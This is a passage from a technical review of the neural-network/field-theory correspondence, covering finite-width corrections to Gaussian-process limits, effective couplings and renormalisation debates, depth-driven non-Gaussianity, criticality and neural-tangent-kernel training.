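Powers of $p$ correspond to derivatives, so the action is local only if $1/\tilde K(p)$ is a polynomial. In one dimension, the kernel $e^{-|x-y|}$ has the transform $2/(1+p^2)$, whose reciprocal is a polynomial, and the action is $\frac{1}{4}\int dx\,(\phi'^2 + \phi^2)$. For the cosine network with $\sigma_a = \sigma_b = 1$, the reciprocal is proportional to $e^{p^2/2}$, a series containing every even power of $p$, so the action contains derivatives of every order. The central limit theorem does not ensure that the reciprocal is a polynomial. The kernel comes from averaging products of nonlinear functions over random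 weights, so a local action requires a deliberate choice of architecture and weight distribution, such as the modified cosine network that Halverson introduced in 2021.

A kernel may also have no inverse at all. The ReLU network without offsets is an example: its outputs depend on only two random slopes, so its covariance matrix for any three inputs is singular, and no ordinary action exists. With offsets, the one-dimensional ReLU network comes surprisingly close to being local. Its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, which for unit $i$ is at $x = -c_i/b_i$. These points are independent from unit to unit, and at infinite width the second derivative $\phi''$ becomes Gaussian noise that is independent from place to place, with strength $4/\left(\pi(1+x^2)^2\right)$. The action is therefore

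$$S[\phi] = \frac{\pi}{8}\int dx\,(1+x^2)^2\,\phi''(x)^2,$$

plus terms that depend only on how the function behaves at the two ends of the line. Inside the line this is local, but the factor $(1+x^2)^2$ makes bends less likely far from the origin, so the statistics differ from place to place, unlike those of the free fields in physics textbooks.

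## 2019 to 2021: finite width as a source of interactions

Real networks have finite width, so their connected four-point function does not vanish. For one hidden layer of $N$ independent units, it equals the connected four-point function of a single unit divided by $N$. In 2019 several researchers began to compute this correction instead of discarding it. A year later, Halverson, Maiti and Stoner treated it as an interaction in the physics sense, with a strength that one can measure from one correlator and use to predict another.

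### The first corrections

Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, studied the output of a network with one hidden layer at a single input. Write $z$ for the output divided by its standard deviation and $\gamma$ for the excess kurtosis, which is proportional to $1/N$. To leading order, the density of the output is

$$p(z) \approx \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{24}\left(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3\right)\right].$$

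A ReLU network of width 100 has $\gamma = 0.15$. This raises the density by 2% at zero and by 19% at three standard deviations, so finite width matters most for rare, large outputs.

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of wide networks from Feynman diagrams*, took a more general approach. They calculated averages over Gaussian parameters using Feynman diagrams, which are drawings that keep track of the pairings in Wick's rule. This let them find how quickly various correlators shrink as width grows, and they applied the results mainly to training.

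In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019), Yaida computed the leading correction layer by layer for networks of any fixed depth and any activation function. Yaida tested the formula by feeding one image of a handwritten digit to networks with two hidden layers, of widths $n$ and $2n$, drawing a million networks for each value of $n$. The predicted distribution of outputs matched the simulated one down to $n \approx 10$ for linear units and $n \approx 30$ for ReLU units. The formula gives an excess kurtosis of 0.9 and 0.75 at those widths, respectively, so in both cases the expansion worked until the excess kurtosis came close to 1. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) is a book-length treatment of how the corrections build up with depth.

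Yaida also derived the first-order correction to Bayesian predictions. For a network with one hidden layer of quadratic units and only a few training images, the predicted accuracy on handwritten digits peaked at a finite width. Yaida suggests that a finite width reduces overfitting, but calculated the peak by putting different widths into the first-order formula and did not measure it in finite networks.

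The corrected distribution is also harder to use than a Gaussian. In a Gaussian process, dropping an input means deleting its row and column from the covariance matrix. Yaida's distribution has a fourth-power term in the exponent, so integrating out the output at one input changes the coefficients for all the others. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) describes the loss of this simple deletion rule as critical for exact inference at finite width.

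### Four-point functions of one-layer networks

For one hidden layer we can get the four-point function exactly. Take

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,g_i(x),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the value of hidden unit $i$, and the output weights $a_i$ are independent of the hidden units and of one another. The connected function of the sum is that of one term divided by $N$, so

$$G_c^{(4)} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}[a^4]\,\mathbb{E}[g(x_1)g(x_2)g(x_3)g(x_4)] - K_{12}K_{34} - K_{13}K_{24} - K_{14}K_{23}\Big).$$

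At a single input this gives a very simple rule. Let $k_a = \mathbb{E}[a^4]/\mathbb{E}[a^2]^2$ be the ordinary kurtosis of the output weights, which is 3 for a Gaussian, and let $k_g$ be the same ratio for the hidden unit. Then

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{k_a k_g - 3}{N}.$$

This holds at every width, not just to leading order.

For ReLU units in one dimension without offsets, take $g(x) = \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ with $a$ and $b$ standard Gaussian. When all four inputs are positive, a unit contributes only if $b$ is positive, which happens half the time, and the average of $b^4$ is 3. So $\mathbb{E}[g(x_1)g(x_2)g(x_3)g(x_4)] = 4\cdot\frac32\,|x_1x_2x_3x_4|$. Multiplying by $\mathbb{E}[a^4] = 3$ gives 18, and each of the three Wick terms subtracts 1. The same argument works for four negative inputs. Altogether,

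$$G_c^{(4)} = \frac{|x_1x_2x_3x_4|}{N}\times\begin{cases}15 & \text{all four inputs on the same side of zero}\\ -1 & \text{two on each side}\\ 0 & \text{three on one side, one on the other.}\end{cases}$$

The sign is negative in the middle case because each unit is active on only one side of zero. A network that happens to have many units active on the right therefore has few active on the left, so a large output on one side makes a large output on the other slightly less likely.

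With standard Gaussian offsets inside the units, as in the earlier ReLU example, some units are active at both 1 and −1. The connected four-point function with two points at 1 and two at −1 then changes from $-1/N$ to $+7.2/N$. The excess kurtosis at a single point stays at $15/N$, whatever the input dimension, because the input to each unit is still Gaussian with mean zero. Yaida's recursion also gives $15/N$, with $5/N$ from each of the three pairings.

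For cosine units, $g(x) = \cos(bx+c)$, the average over the phase $c$ works as it did for a single unit:

$$G_c^{(4)} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{8}\Big(E_{12|34} + E_{13|24} + E_{14|23}\Big) - K_{12}K_{34} - K_{13}K_{24} - K_{14}K_{23}\right],$$

with $E_{12|34} = e^{-\sigma_b^2(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)^2/2}$ and the other two defined in the same way. The kernel depends on the output weights only through $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, but the four-point function also contains $\mathbb{E}[a^4]$. We can therefore change the interactions without touching the kernel, by choosing output weights with the same variance and a different fourth moment. At a single point, a ReLU unit has $k_g = 6$ and a cosine unit has $k_g = 1.5$, which gives the following values of the excess kurtosis:

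| Distribution of output weights | Kurtosis of the weights | ReLU units | Cosine units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 15/N | 1.5/N |
| Uniform, centred on zero | 1.8 | 7.8/N | −0.3/N |
| Constant size (random sign for ReLU) | 1 | 3/N | −1.5/N |

The cosine column shows that the Gaussian limit does not determine the interactions, or even their sign. All three cosine networks have the same kernel at every width and converge to the same Gaussian process. At finite width, the network with Gaussian output weights has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the one with constant amplitude has lighter tails. The lighter tails make sense because a sum of $N$ cosines of fixed amplitude is bounded.

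The connected four-point functions of the two networks also differ when the points are separated. With $\sigma_b = 1$, $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 1$, two points at $x$ and two at $y$, the function is $0.367/N$ for Gaussian weights and $-0.167/N$ for constant amplitude when $x$ and $y$ are a distance 1 apart. At distance 3, it is $0.5/N$ for Gaussian weights and nearly zero for constant amplitude.

In a one-layer network with Gaussian output weights, the excess kurtosis at a single input is never negative. The average of $g^4$ is at least the square of the average of $g^2$, so $k_g \ge 1$ and $3k_g - 3 \ge 0$. The excess kurtosis is zero only when each unit's output has constant magnitude, for example when it is always +1 or −1. The network's output is then exactly Gaussian at each input, but not jointly Gaussian across several inputs.

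### An effective field theory for network outputs

An effective field theory describes a system at the scale of interest without a complete account of what lies beneath it. Halverson and colleagues give the example of Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay. Fermi let four particles interact at a single point, and the theory worked decades before anyone discovered the W boson that mediates the process. Halverson and colleagues proposed to treat finite-width networks in the same spirit: start from a Gaussian action, add the simplest terms that the symmetries allow, fit their coefficients to some correlators, and predict others. Their action is

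$$S[\phi] = S_G[\phi] + \int d^dx\,\left[\lambda\,\phi(x)^4 + \lambda_6\,\phi(x)^6\right],$$

where $S_G$ is quadratic and the coefficients $\lambda$ and $\lambda_6$ are called couplings. Odd powers drop out because $\phi$ and $-\phi$ are equally likely. The simplest way to reproduce the known scaling of the connected correlators with width is to let $\lambda$ scale as $1/N$ and $\lambda_6$ as $1/N^2$, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only new number to leading order.

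To connect $\lambda$ with the correlators, expand the probability density for small $\lambda$:

$$e^{-S} \approx e^{-S_G}\left(1 - \lambda\int d^dy\,\phi(y)^4\right).$$

The average of $\phi(x_1)\cdots\phi(x_4)$ now contains a term with eight fields, four at the chosen inputs and four at $y$. Apply Wick's rule to it. The connected pairings join each field at an input to one of the fields at $y$, and there are $4! = 24$ ways to do so. Hence

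$$G_c^{(4)}(x_1,\dots,x_4) \approx -24\,\lambda\int d^dy\,\prod_{i=1}^{4}K(x_i,y).$$

The two-point function of these networks equals $K$ at every width. Other pairings would change it, so the quadratic part $S_G$ has to shift to cancel the change. Halverson and colleagues therefore use the exact $K$ throughout and drop the diagrams that would correct it.

Because of the minus sign, heavy tails require a negative $\lambda$ if the kernel is positive. The networks that Halverson and colleagues tested all have Gaussian output weights, so they have heavy tails and need a negative $\lambda$. (Their table of fitted couplings lists mostly positive values because that part of the paper uses the opposite sign convention.) With a negative $\lambda$ and no further terms, $e^{-S}$ grows without limit for large $\phi$ and can't be a probability density. The quartic action is therefore only a tool for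 computing low-order correlators at small $\lambda$. Demirtas and colleagues later developed a systematic way to reconstruct an action from all the connected correlators.

### The experiments of 2020

The experiments used three architectures, each with one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and a single output. Erf-net applies the error function and ReLU-net applies the ReLU. Gauss-net, which the paper introduced, applies an exponential and divides it by a factor that depends on the input. For one-dimensional inputs and unit variances, this makes the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, apart from a constant. For each architecture, Halverson and colleagues evaluated ten million networks at each of ten widths between 2 and 1,000, using six one-dimensional inputs.

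At every width, the two-point functions agreed with the kernel within the noise. The deviation of the four- and six-point functions from Wick's rule fell as $1/N$ until it was smaller than the noise. For ReLU-net, the exact formula above gives a relative deviation of $5/N$ in the four-point function. One run of 100,000 networks has a sampling error of about 1% in this ratio, so the deviation should be lost in the noise at a width of about 500. The connected six-point function fell as $1/N^2$ for ReLU-net and Gauss-net, as predicted, but for Erf-net it was below the noise at every width.

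In their main test, Halverson and colleagues measured $\lambda$ from the four-point function and used it to predict the six-point function at the same width. They did this at width 5 for Erf-net, 20 for ReLU-net and 1,000 for Gauss-net. In each case, Wick's rule alone did not reproduce the measured six-point function, and the quartic term accounted for most or all of the difference.

For ReLU-net we can check this against the exact answer. With the variance scaled to 1, the sixth moment at a point is

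$$\mu_6 = 15 + \frac{225}{N} + \frac{660}{N^2}.$$

The first term is the Gaussian prediction, the second comes from the connected four-point function, and the third is the sixth cumulant, which the quartic coupling doesn't capture at first order. At $N = 20$ the terms are 15, 11.25 and 1.65. Even though this network is far from Gaussian, Wick's rule accounts for 54% of the six-point function, and adding the quartic term raises the figure to 94%.

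Gauss-net is less favourable to the scaling argument than its large width suggests, because exponential units have very heavy tails. Near $x = 0$ their kurtosis is $e^4 \approx 55$, and the excess kurtosis of the output without its final offset is about $161/N$. With the offset included, the exact sixth moment at width 1,000 has a Gaussian part of 120, a quartic contribution of 4.8 and a sixth cumulant of 2.4. The sixth cumulant is therefore half as large as the quartic contribution, although by the scaling argument it should be suppressed by another factor of $N$. The reported match was excellent, perhaps partly because much of the sixth cumulant comes from draws so rare that a sample of ten million networks will usually miss them.

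Halverson and colleagues also asked whether $\lambda$ is the same for all inputs. They borrowed a principle from particle physics to conjecture that the couplings are constant, or nearly constant, if the kernel is translation-invariant, meaning it depends only on $x-y$. They fitted a constant $\lambda$ to the four-point function at one set of inputs and tested it on another. The average error was 0.015% for Gauss-net, 0.0035% for ReLU-net and 0.03% for Erf-net. Letting $\lambda$ vary with $x^2$ reduced the error for all three networks, but only slightly for Gauss-net.

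These are weak tests of the conjecture. All the Gauss-net inputs were within 0.01 of zero and all the Erf-net inputs within 0.012, and almost any smooth function looks constant over such a short range. The ReLU-net inputs covered a wider range, from 0.2 to 1.2. But without biases, each ReLU network's output is proportional to its input when the input is positive, so the ensemble's four-point function is always a constant times $x_1x_2x_3x_4$.

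In fact, the conjecture fails for Gauss-net itself. The exact fourth cumulant at a point is

$$\frac{3e^{4(1+x^2)} - 3}{N},$$

which is $161/N$ at $x = 0$ and about $8{,}900/N$ at $x = 1$. A translation-invariant kernel with constant couplings would give the same value everywhere. So a symmetry of the kernel need not be a symmetry of the interactions, just as the kernel doesn't determine their sign. The cosine networks do better on this point, because averaging over the phase makes every correlator translation-invariant.

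### How the coupling depends on the cutoff

For ReLU-net, the integral over $y$ in the four-point formula diverges because the kernel grows in proportion to $|y|$. Halverson and colleagues restricted each component of $y$ to between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$, and called $\Lambda$ the cutoff. The measured correlators can't depend on the choice of $\Lambda$, so $\lambda$ must change with $\Lambda$ to compensate, which physicists call a renormalisation group flow.

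In one dimension the calculation takes two lines. ReLU-net in these experiments has $K(x,y) = xy/2$ for positive inputs, and its exact connected function is $15\,x_1x_2x_3x_4/(4N)$. The quartic formula gives

$$-24\,\lambda\int_0^\Lambda dy\,\frac{x_1x_2x_3x_4\,y^4}{16} = -0.3\,\lambda\,\Lambda^5\,x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

Setting the two equal yields

$$\lambda = -\frac{12.5}{N\Lambda^5}.$$

For width 20 and a cutoff of 100, this has size $6.25\times10^{-11}$, close to the $6.2\times10^{-11}$ that Halverson and colleagues report from their fit. In $d$ dimensions the same reasoning gives

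$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\log\Lambda} = -(d+4)\,\lambda.$$

They plotted $\lambda$ against $\Lambda$ on logarithmic axes for one, two and three input dimensions and found slopes very close to −5, −6 and −7.

The agreement is less informative than it looks, because any ensemble with the same kernel would give the same slope. To measure $\lambda$ at a given cutoff, one divides the measured four-point deviation by an integral over the kernel. The deviation doesn't depend on the cutoff, so the slope comes entirely from the integral.

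The argument for ignoring $\lambda_6$ has a similar problem. In one dimension, $\lambda_6$ shrinks as $\Lambda^{-7}$ but multiplies an integral that grows as $\Lambda^7$, so its effect on the correlators stays the same. Halverson and colleagues conclude that $\lambda_6$ becomes negligible at large cutoffs because it shrinks faster than $\lambda$. At width 20, however, the sixth cumulant makes up 6% of ReLU-net's six-point function at any cutoff, and only a larger width reduces that share.

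### A non-perturbative alternative

Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2021), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, accept the basic proposal but dispute this use of renormalisation. In physics, the cutoff normally limits the finest detail that a field can have. Lowering it means averaging over the small-scale fluctuations and finding an action for what remains. Halverson and colleagues' cutoff instead limits how large the inputs can be, so changing it doesn't average over any fluctuations. Erbin and colleagues compare this to simulating a material in boxes of increasing size and extrapolating to an infinite one, which is useful but isn't a renormalisation flow. They place the cutoff at the resolution of the data, which is ultimately set by how many digits a computer uses to store an input.

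They also reject the claim that Gauss-net needs no renormalisation because its integrals converge. Renormalisation relates the coefficients in the action to measured quantities, and the two differ whenever there are interactions, even if nothing diverges. This seems right, though the disagreement is largely about what each side means by "renormalisation".

Another objection is that the term $\lambda\,\phi(x)^4$ is local, meaning that it multiplies four fields at the same point. This is natural for particles in space, but a network's inputs needn't behave like positions. For instance, if an input lists a person's age and income, rotating one into the other makes no sense. Erbin and colleagues therefore consider actions that multiply fields at different points or treat each component of the input separately.

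The cosine networks show that the concern is justified even in one dimension. For four points at 0, 10, 20 and 30, with $\sigma_b = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 1$, the kernel between any two points is practically zero, so a local quartic term would give almost no connected correlation. But $0 + 30 = 10 + 20$, so one of the three exponentials in the exact formula equals 1, and the connected function is $0.375/N$ for Gaussian output weights and $0.125/N$ for constant amplitude. The interactions extend over the whole line because each cosine does.

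The $\phi^4$ term is compatible with the independent hidden units that the $1/N$ scaling assumes. Erbin and colleagues raise the difficulty that $\phi^4$ multiplies contributions from different units, which seems to couple them. But the quartic term describes the density of the sum $\phi$, not the joint density of the units. A sum of independent non-Gaussian contributions generally has a density whose logarithm isn't quadratic.

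Their own method avoids the assumption that couplings are small. It uses a functional $\Gamma_k$, called the effective action, which includes the fluctuations with momentum above $k$ (those finer than a length of about $1/k$). To hold back the remaining fluctuations, one adds a term $r_k(p^2)$ to the quadratic action that is large for momenta below $k$ and negligible above it. At the highest $k$, $\Gamma_k$ is the original action. At $k = 0$ it includes everything and encodes the full correlators. In between it obeys the Wetterich equation,

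$$\frac{d\Gamma_k}{dk} = \frac12\int\frac{d^dp}{(2\pi)^d}\,\frac{dr_k(p^2)}{dk}\left(\Gamma_k^{(2)} + r_k\right)^{-1}(p,-p),$$

where $\Gamma_k^{(2)}$ is the second derivative of $\Gamma_k$ with respect to the field. The equation is formally exact, but solving it requires an approximation. Erbin and colleagues keep the quartic and sextic terms, which covers effects up to order $1/N^2$.

Physicists usually know the action at small scales and want to compute the correlators, but for these networks they know the exact two-point function from the start and have to look for the small-scale action. Many different actions can produce the same correlators within measurement error, so they can hope to find at best a family of actions.

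Near the Gaussian theory, the quartic coupling $u$, expressed in units of $k$, obeys

$$k\,\frac{du}{dk} = (d-4)\,u + \cdots$$

As $k$ falls, $u$ grows if there are fewer than four input dimensions and shrinks if there are more, in which case the theory looks more Gaussian at coarser resolution. This is the standard result for a local $\phi^4$ theory, and the approximation assumes both locality and translation invariance. The four-point function of Gauss-net, the paper's main example, is not translation-invariant, so the result can apply to Gauss-net at most near the origin.

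Erbin and colleagues also describe an "active" version of the flow, which keeps the data fixed and changes $\sigma_W$, the standard deviation that sets the scale of the weights. Gauss-net's kernel falls off over a distance proportional to $1/\sigma_W$, so changing $\sigma_W$ is like changing the scale of observation. They conclude that networks with different $\sigma_W$ lie on one renormalisation trajectory, and that results for one value can be used to predict those for the others. Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary present this again as a major outcome in *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence* (2022), and call their numerical results preliminary.

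For Gauss-net, though, one can predict every correlator at a new $\sigma_W$ by rescaling the old ones, without solving a flow equation. Doubling $\sigma_W$, for example, doubles every weight, and the hidden units depend on the input only through its product with the weights. Apart from the final offset, which Erbin and colleagues leave out, the new network's output at $x$ is therefore exactly twice the old network's output at $2x$, at any width.

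## 2019 to 2023: how depth and training make units dependent

With one hidden layer of $N$ independent units, the connected four-point function of the output is proportional to $1/N$. Adding hidden layers makes the units dependent, and the deviation from a Gaussian then grows with depth. Training also makes units dependent, because each weight changes in response to the output of the whole network. Only through training can a network learn about its data, so the two effects need separate treatment.

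### What the units of a layer share

With Gaussian weights, the units of a layer share only a random covariance, which is an average over the units below. At one input $x$ this is a single random variance $\Sigma$, so unit $i$ receives $z_i = \sqrt{\Sigma}\,g_i$ with independent standard Gaussians $g_i$. Averaging over all draws gives, for two different units $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]^2 = 3\,\mathrm{Var}(\Sigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}[z_i^2z_j^2] - \mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2] = \mathrm{Var}(\Sigma).$$

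The variance of $\Sigma$ therefore measures both the non-Gaussianity of one unit and the dependence between two.

The output is also Gaussian given the last hidden layer, so its excess kurtosis is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(\Sigma)/\mathbb{E}[\Sigma]^2$, where $\Sigma$ is now the output's variance given that layer. The remaining step is to calculate how much $\Sigma$ fluctuates after $L$ layers.

### The deep linear network

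Without a nonlinearity, we can do this exactly. We use $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, no offsets, and Gaussian weights with variance 1/fan-in, where the fan-in is the number of values a unit receives. The network's output is linear in $x$, but it is a sum of products of $L+1$ weights, so it is not generally Gaussian even though the weights are. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) shows that averaging over one layer's weights multiplies the two-point function by a constant. That constant is 1 here, so $K(x,y) = x\cdot y/d$ at any width and depth.

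The first hidden layer receives Gaussians of variance $|x|^2/d$. Each hidden layer then multiplies the variance by an average of $N$ squared standard Gaussians,

$$\Sigma = \frac{|x|^2}{d}\,R_1R_2\cdots R_L, \qquad R_\ell = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g_{\ell j}^2.$$

The factors $R_\ell$ are independent, with mean 1 and $\mathbb{E}[R_\ell^2] = 1 + 2/N$. So $\mathbb{E}[\phi^4] = 3\,(1+2/N)^L\,K(x,x)^2$, and

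$$\text{excess kurtosis} = 3\left[\left(1+\frac2N\right)^L - 1\right].$$

At $N = 100$ this is 0.06 for one hidden layer and about 5.1 for fifty. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* derives the same moments by counting the pairings of weights in Wick's rule.

When $L$ is much smaller than $N$, the formula is close to $6L/N$. If $L$ and $N$ grow together with a fixed ratio $r = L/N$, it tends to $3(e^{2r}-1)$ rather than zero. A network with 500 layers of width 1,000 has an excess kurtosis of 5.15, slightly more than the network with 50 layers of width 100. Widening a network therefore makes it more Gaussian only if its depth grows more slowly than its width. At a fixed width, the excess kurtosis grows exponentially with depth.

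The logarithm $\log(\Sigma/K)$ is a sum of $L$ independent terms, each with mean about $-1/N$ and variance about $2/N$, so in the joint limit it becomes Gaussian with mean $-r$ and variance $2r$. The output is then a Gaussian number multiplied by an independent log-normal amplitude, and its moment of order $2m$ is $e^{m(m-1)r}$ times the Gaussian value.

The product has a useful extension to many inputs. Multiply the weight matrices starting from the output end instead, and leave the first layer until last. Given all the later weights, the network is a Gaussian process in $x$, and the later weights affect only its overall scale. So $\phi(x) = \sqrt{S}\,G(x)$, where $G$ is a Gaussian process with kernel $x\cdot y/d$ and $S = R_1\cdots R_L$ is one random number for all inputs. It follows that

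$$G_c^{(4)} = \left[\left(1+\frac2N\right)^L-1\right]\left(K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}\right).$$

These interactions come from an unknown overall scale, and someone who saw a single draw of the network could not detect them.

With one hidden layer and $K(x,x) = 1$, the generating function $Z(J) = \mathbb{E}[e^{J\phi}]$ equals $(1-J^2/N)^{-N/2}$, which is finite for $|J| < \sqrt N$. With two or more hidden layers, it is infinite for every nonzero $J$ because the tails of the output fall more slowly than any exponential. All the moments still exist, but they no longer determine the distribution, so a different ensemble can have exactly the same correlators at a given input.

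The heavy tails also make simulation harder. When estimated from 100,000 networks, the four-point function of a Gaussian output has a relative standard error of 1%. For a linear network of width 100, the error is about 7.5% with 50 hidden layers and more than 50% with 100 hidden layers.

### Non-linear networks

In a non-linear network, the next layer's variance depends on the current one through the activation function $\sigma$. Write $v_\ell$ for the variance of $\Sigma$ at layer $\ell$. To leading order in $1/N$,

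$$v_{\ell+1} = \frac{C_W^2}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\sigma(z)^2\right] + \chi^2\,v_\ell, \qquad \chi = \frac{dK^{(\ell+1)}(x,x)}{dK^{(\ell)}(x,x)},$$

where $z$ is Gaussian with variance $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$. The first term is the new noise from averaging over $N$ units. The second is the noise from earlier layers: a small change in the variance entering a layer comes out multiplied by $\chi$. Yaida found this recursion in 2019, and Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved it, along with similar recursions for the sixth and eighth cumulants.

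The recursion also shows when to expect $L/N$. Suppose the kernel has settled at a nonzero value. If $\chi$ is below 1, fluctuations from earlier layers die out, and $v_\ell$ levels off at a multiple of $1/N$ however deep the network is. If $\chi$ is above 1, $v_\ell$ grows exponentially with depth. If $\chi$ is exactly 1, each layer adds a contribution of order $1/N$, and the total grows as $L/N$. Tuning to criticality means choosing the weight and offset variances so that neither the signal nor small differences between inputs grow or shrink exponentially. Practitioners already do this because very deep plain networks are otherwise hard to train.

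ReLU networks without offsets are simple because scaling a layer's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. At $C_W = 2$, each layer multiplies $\Sigma$ by an independent factor with mean 1 and second moment $1+5/N$, so the excess kurtosis is exactly $3[(1+5/N)^L-1]$. For one layer, this is the $15/N$ found earlier.

| Width | Hidden layers | Excess kurtosis, linear | Excess kurtosis, ReLU |
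|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.66 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.07 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5.15 | 33.3 |

For tanh, criticality requires $C_W = 1$ and no offsets. The kernel then falls slowly with depth, as $1/(2\ell)$. Hanin's solution gives an excess kurtosis of $2L/N$ to leading order, compared with $6L/N$ for linear units and $15L/N$ for ReLU. The tanh value is the lowest because saturation makes later layers shrink a large signal more than a small one, which counteracts fluctuations between draws.

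Hanin also proved that, for any fixed depth and under mild conditions on the activation function, the connected correlator of $2k$ outputs is at most of order $1/N^{k-1}$, as it would be if the units were independent. The proof uses the fact that the correlators of the outputs are sums of cumulants of $\Sigma$. The units that $\Sigma$ averages over are dependent, but too weakly to change the powers of $N$.

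But the constants in this theorem may grow with depth, so it doesn't cover networks whose depth and width grow together. For ReLU-type units the joint limit at a single input is again a Gaussian times a log-normal. Hanin conjectured that other critical networks also have a limiting distribution that depends only on $L/N$ and the activation function, and supported this by showing that the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants of tanh-like networks scale as the first, second and third powers of $L/N$.

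A limit for the output at one input does not establish a limit for the whole field. In an infinitely wide ReLU network, the angle between the signals from two inputs shrinks roughly as $3\pi/\ell$ with depth $\ell$. Hanin suggests that a useful joint limit would have to magnify the distances between inputs as depth grows, but leaves this open.

### Diagrams for deep networks

The same recursion follows from a set of diagrams in Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*. Their basic interaction joins two lines from layer $\ell$ to one unit $j$ of the layer below. The line pair attaches to the fluctuation

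$$\Delta_j(x,y) = \sigma(z_j(x))\,\sigma(z_j(y)) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(z_j(x))\,\sigma(z_j(y))\right],$$

and each such vertex carries a factor $C_W/N$.

The connected four-point function is calculated by splitting the four outputs into two pairs and attaching one pair to unit $j$ and the other to unit $k$. The terms with $j = k$ give the new noise in the recursion. There are $N$ of them, each with two factors of $1/N$, so their total is of order $1/N$. The terms with $j \neq k$ give the inherited noise. There are about $N^2$ of them, which cancels the two factors of $1/N$, but the fluctuations of the two units are independent at infinite width, so these terms contribute only through the connected four-point function of the layer below, which is itself of order $1/N$.

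The Gaussian density of a layer contains a normalising factor that depends on the layer below. Banta and colleagues represent this factor with extra anticommuting fields called ghosts, borrowed from gauge theory. Loops of ghosts cancel the loops of ordinary units that would otherwise let later layers influence earlier ones.

The diagrams also show why people can tune correlators of every order with only two numbers, the weight and offset variances. A small change in the connected correlator of $2k$ outputs passes to the next layer through $k$ copies of the same response function, a version of $\chi$ that depends on the inputs. If that function preserves changes in the two-point function, it also preserves changes in all the higher correlators. Banta and colleagues show that this holds to leading order in $1/N$ for ReLU-like and tanh-like networks at criticality.

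### Average networks and typical ones

All of these correlators are averages over the ensemble, and in deep networks the average can be far from the value for a typical draw. In the linear network, $S$ has mean 1 at every depth, but its typical value is about $e^{-L/N}$. With 500 layers of width 100, the typical value is about 0.007, and the mean stays at 1 because a few networks have very large outputs.

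*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) applied this distinction to the distance between the signals from two nearby inputs. The logarithm of the distance performs a random walk from layer to layer. On the critical line calculated for infinite width, the walk drifts downwards at a rate proportional to $1/N$, so the distance shrinks in most networks. Keeping the typical distance constant requires raising the weight variance by about $8/N$ for tanh networks with an offset variance of 0.05.

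Earlier calculations of ensemble averages had found no shift of the critical line at order $1/N$, but simulations had found the transition at a larger weight variance. According to Caesar, the results differ because rare networks in which the distance grows dominate the averages.

This difference affects training because gradients follow the same random walk back through the layers. Caesar found that, at width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output on the infinite-width critical line and 0.83 times on the corrected line. Someone training a single network needs the corrected line, although the field theory's correlators describe the average over networks.

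### Training at infinite width

Now train the network by gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, on the loss $\frac12\sum_\alpha(\phi(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha)^2$. By the chain rule, the output changes as

$$\frac{d\phi_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_\alpha\Theta_t(x,x_\alpha)\left(\phi_t(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha\right), \qquad \Theta_t(x,y) = \sum_i\frac{\partial\phi_t(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial\phi_t(y)}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

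The function $\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Its ensemble average is a correlator of derivatives of the output. Dyer and Gur-Ari used their diagrams to bound how such correlators scale with width.

At infinite width, with the usual scaling of the weights, $\Theta$ is the same in every draw and stays fixed during training. The equation is then linear, and its solution is

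$$\phi_t(x) = \phi_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(1-e^{-t\,\Theta(X,X)}\right)\left(\phi_0(X)-Y\right),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for all the training inputs and targets. The trained output is a fixed linear combination of initial outputs plus a constant. The initial outputs are jointly Gaussian, so the ensemble stays Gaussian at all times. Its mean is no longer zero, and after long training all the networks agree on the training inputs but still differ elsewhere. Halverson points out that the late-time one-point function, the mean prediction of infinitely many trained networks, is therefore exactly solvable.

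This result depends on the squared error. With most other losses, the right-hand side is not linear in $\phi$. Demirtas and colleagues note that gradient descent generally makes the ensemble non-Gaussian. They also note that training only the last layer's weights gives the Bayesian posterior for the network's original kernel, which connects gradient descent to Neal's programme.

### How weights become correlated

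A network with a fixed tangent kernel learns without appreciably changing its hidden layers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but all require at least that training change the hidden activations. The usual infinite-width limit does not meet this requirement, but changing one factor in front of the output gives a limit that does. In the notation of *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), the output is a sum over units divided by $\gamma N$. A very small $\gamma$ gives the fixed-kernel limit, while a fixed $\gamma$ lets the features change even as $N\to\infty$.

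A linear network with one hidden layer shows what happens to the weights. Let

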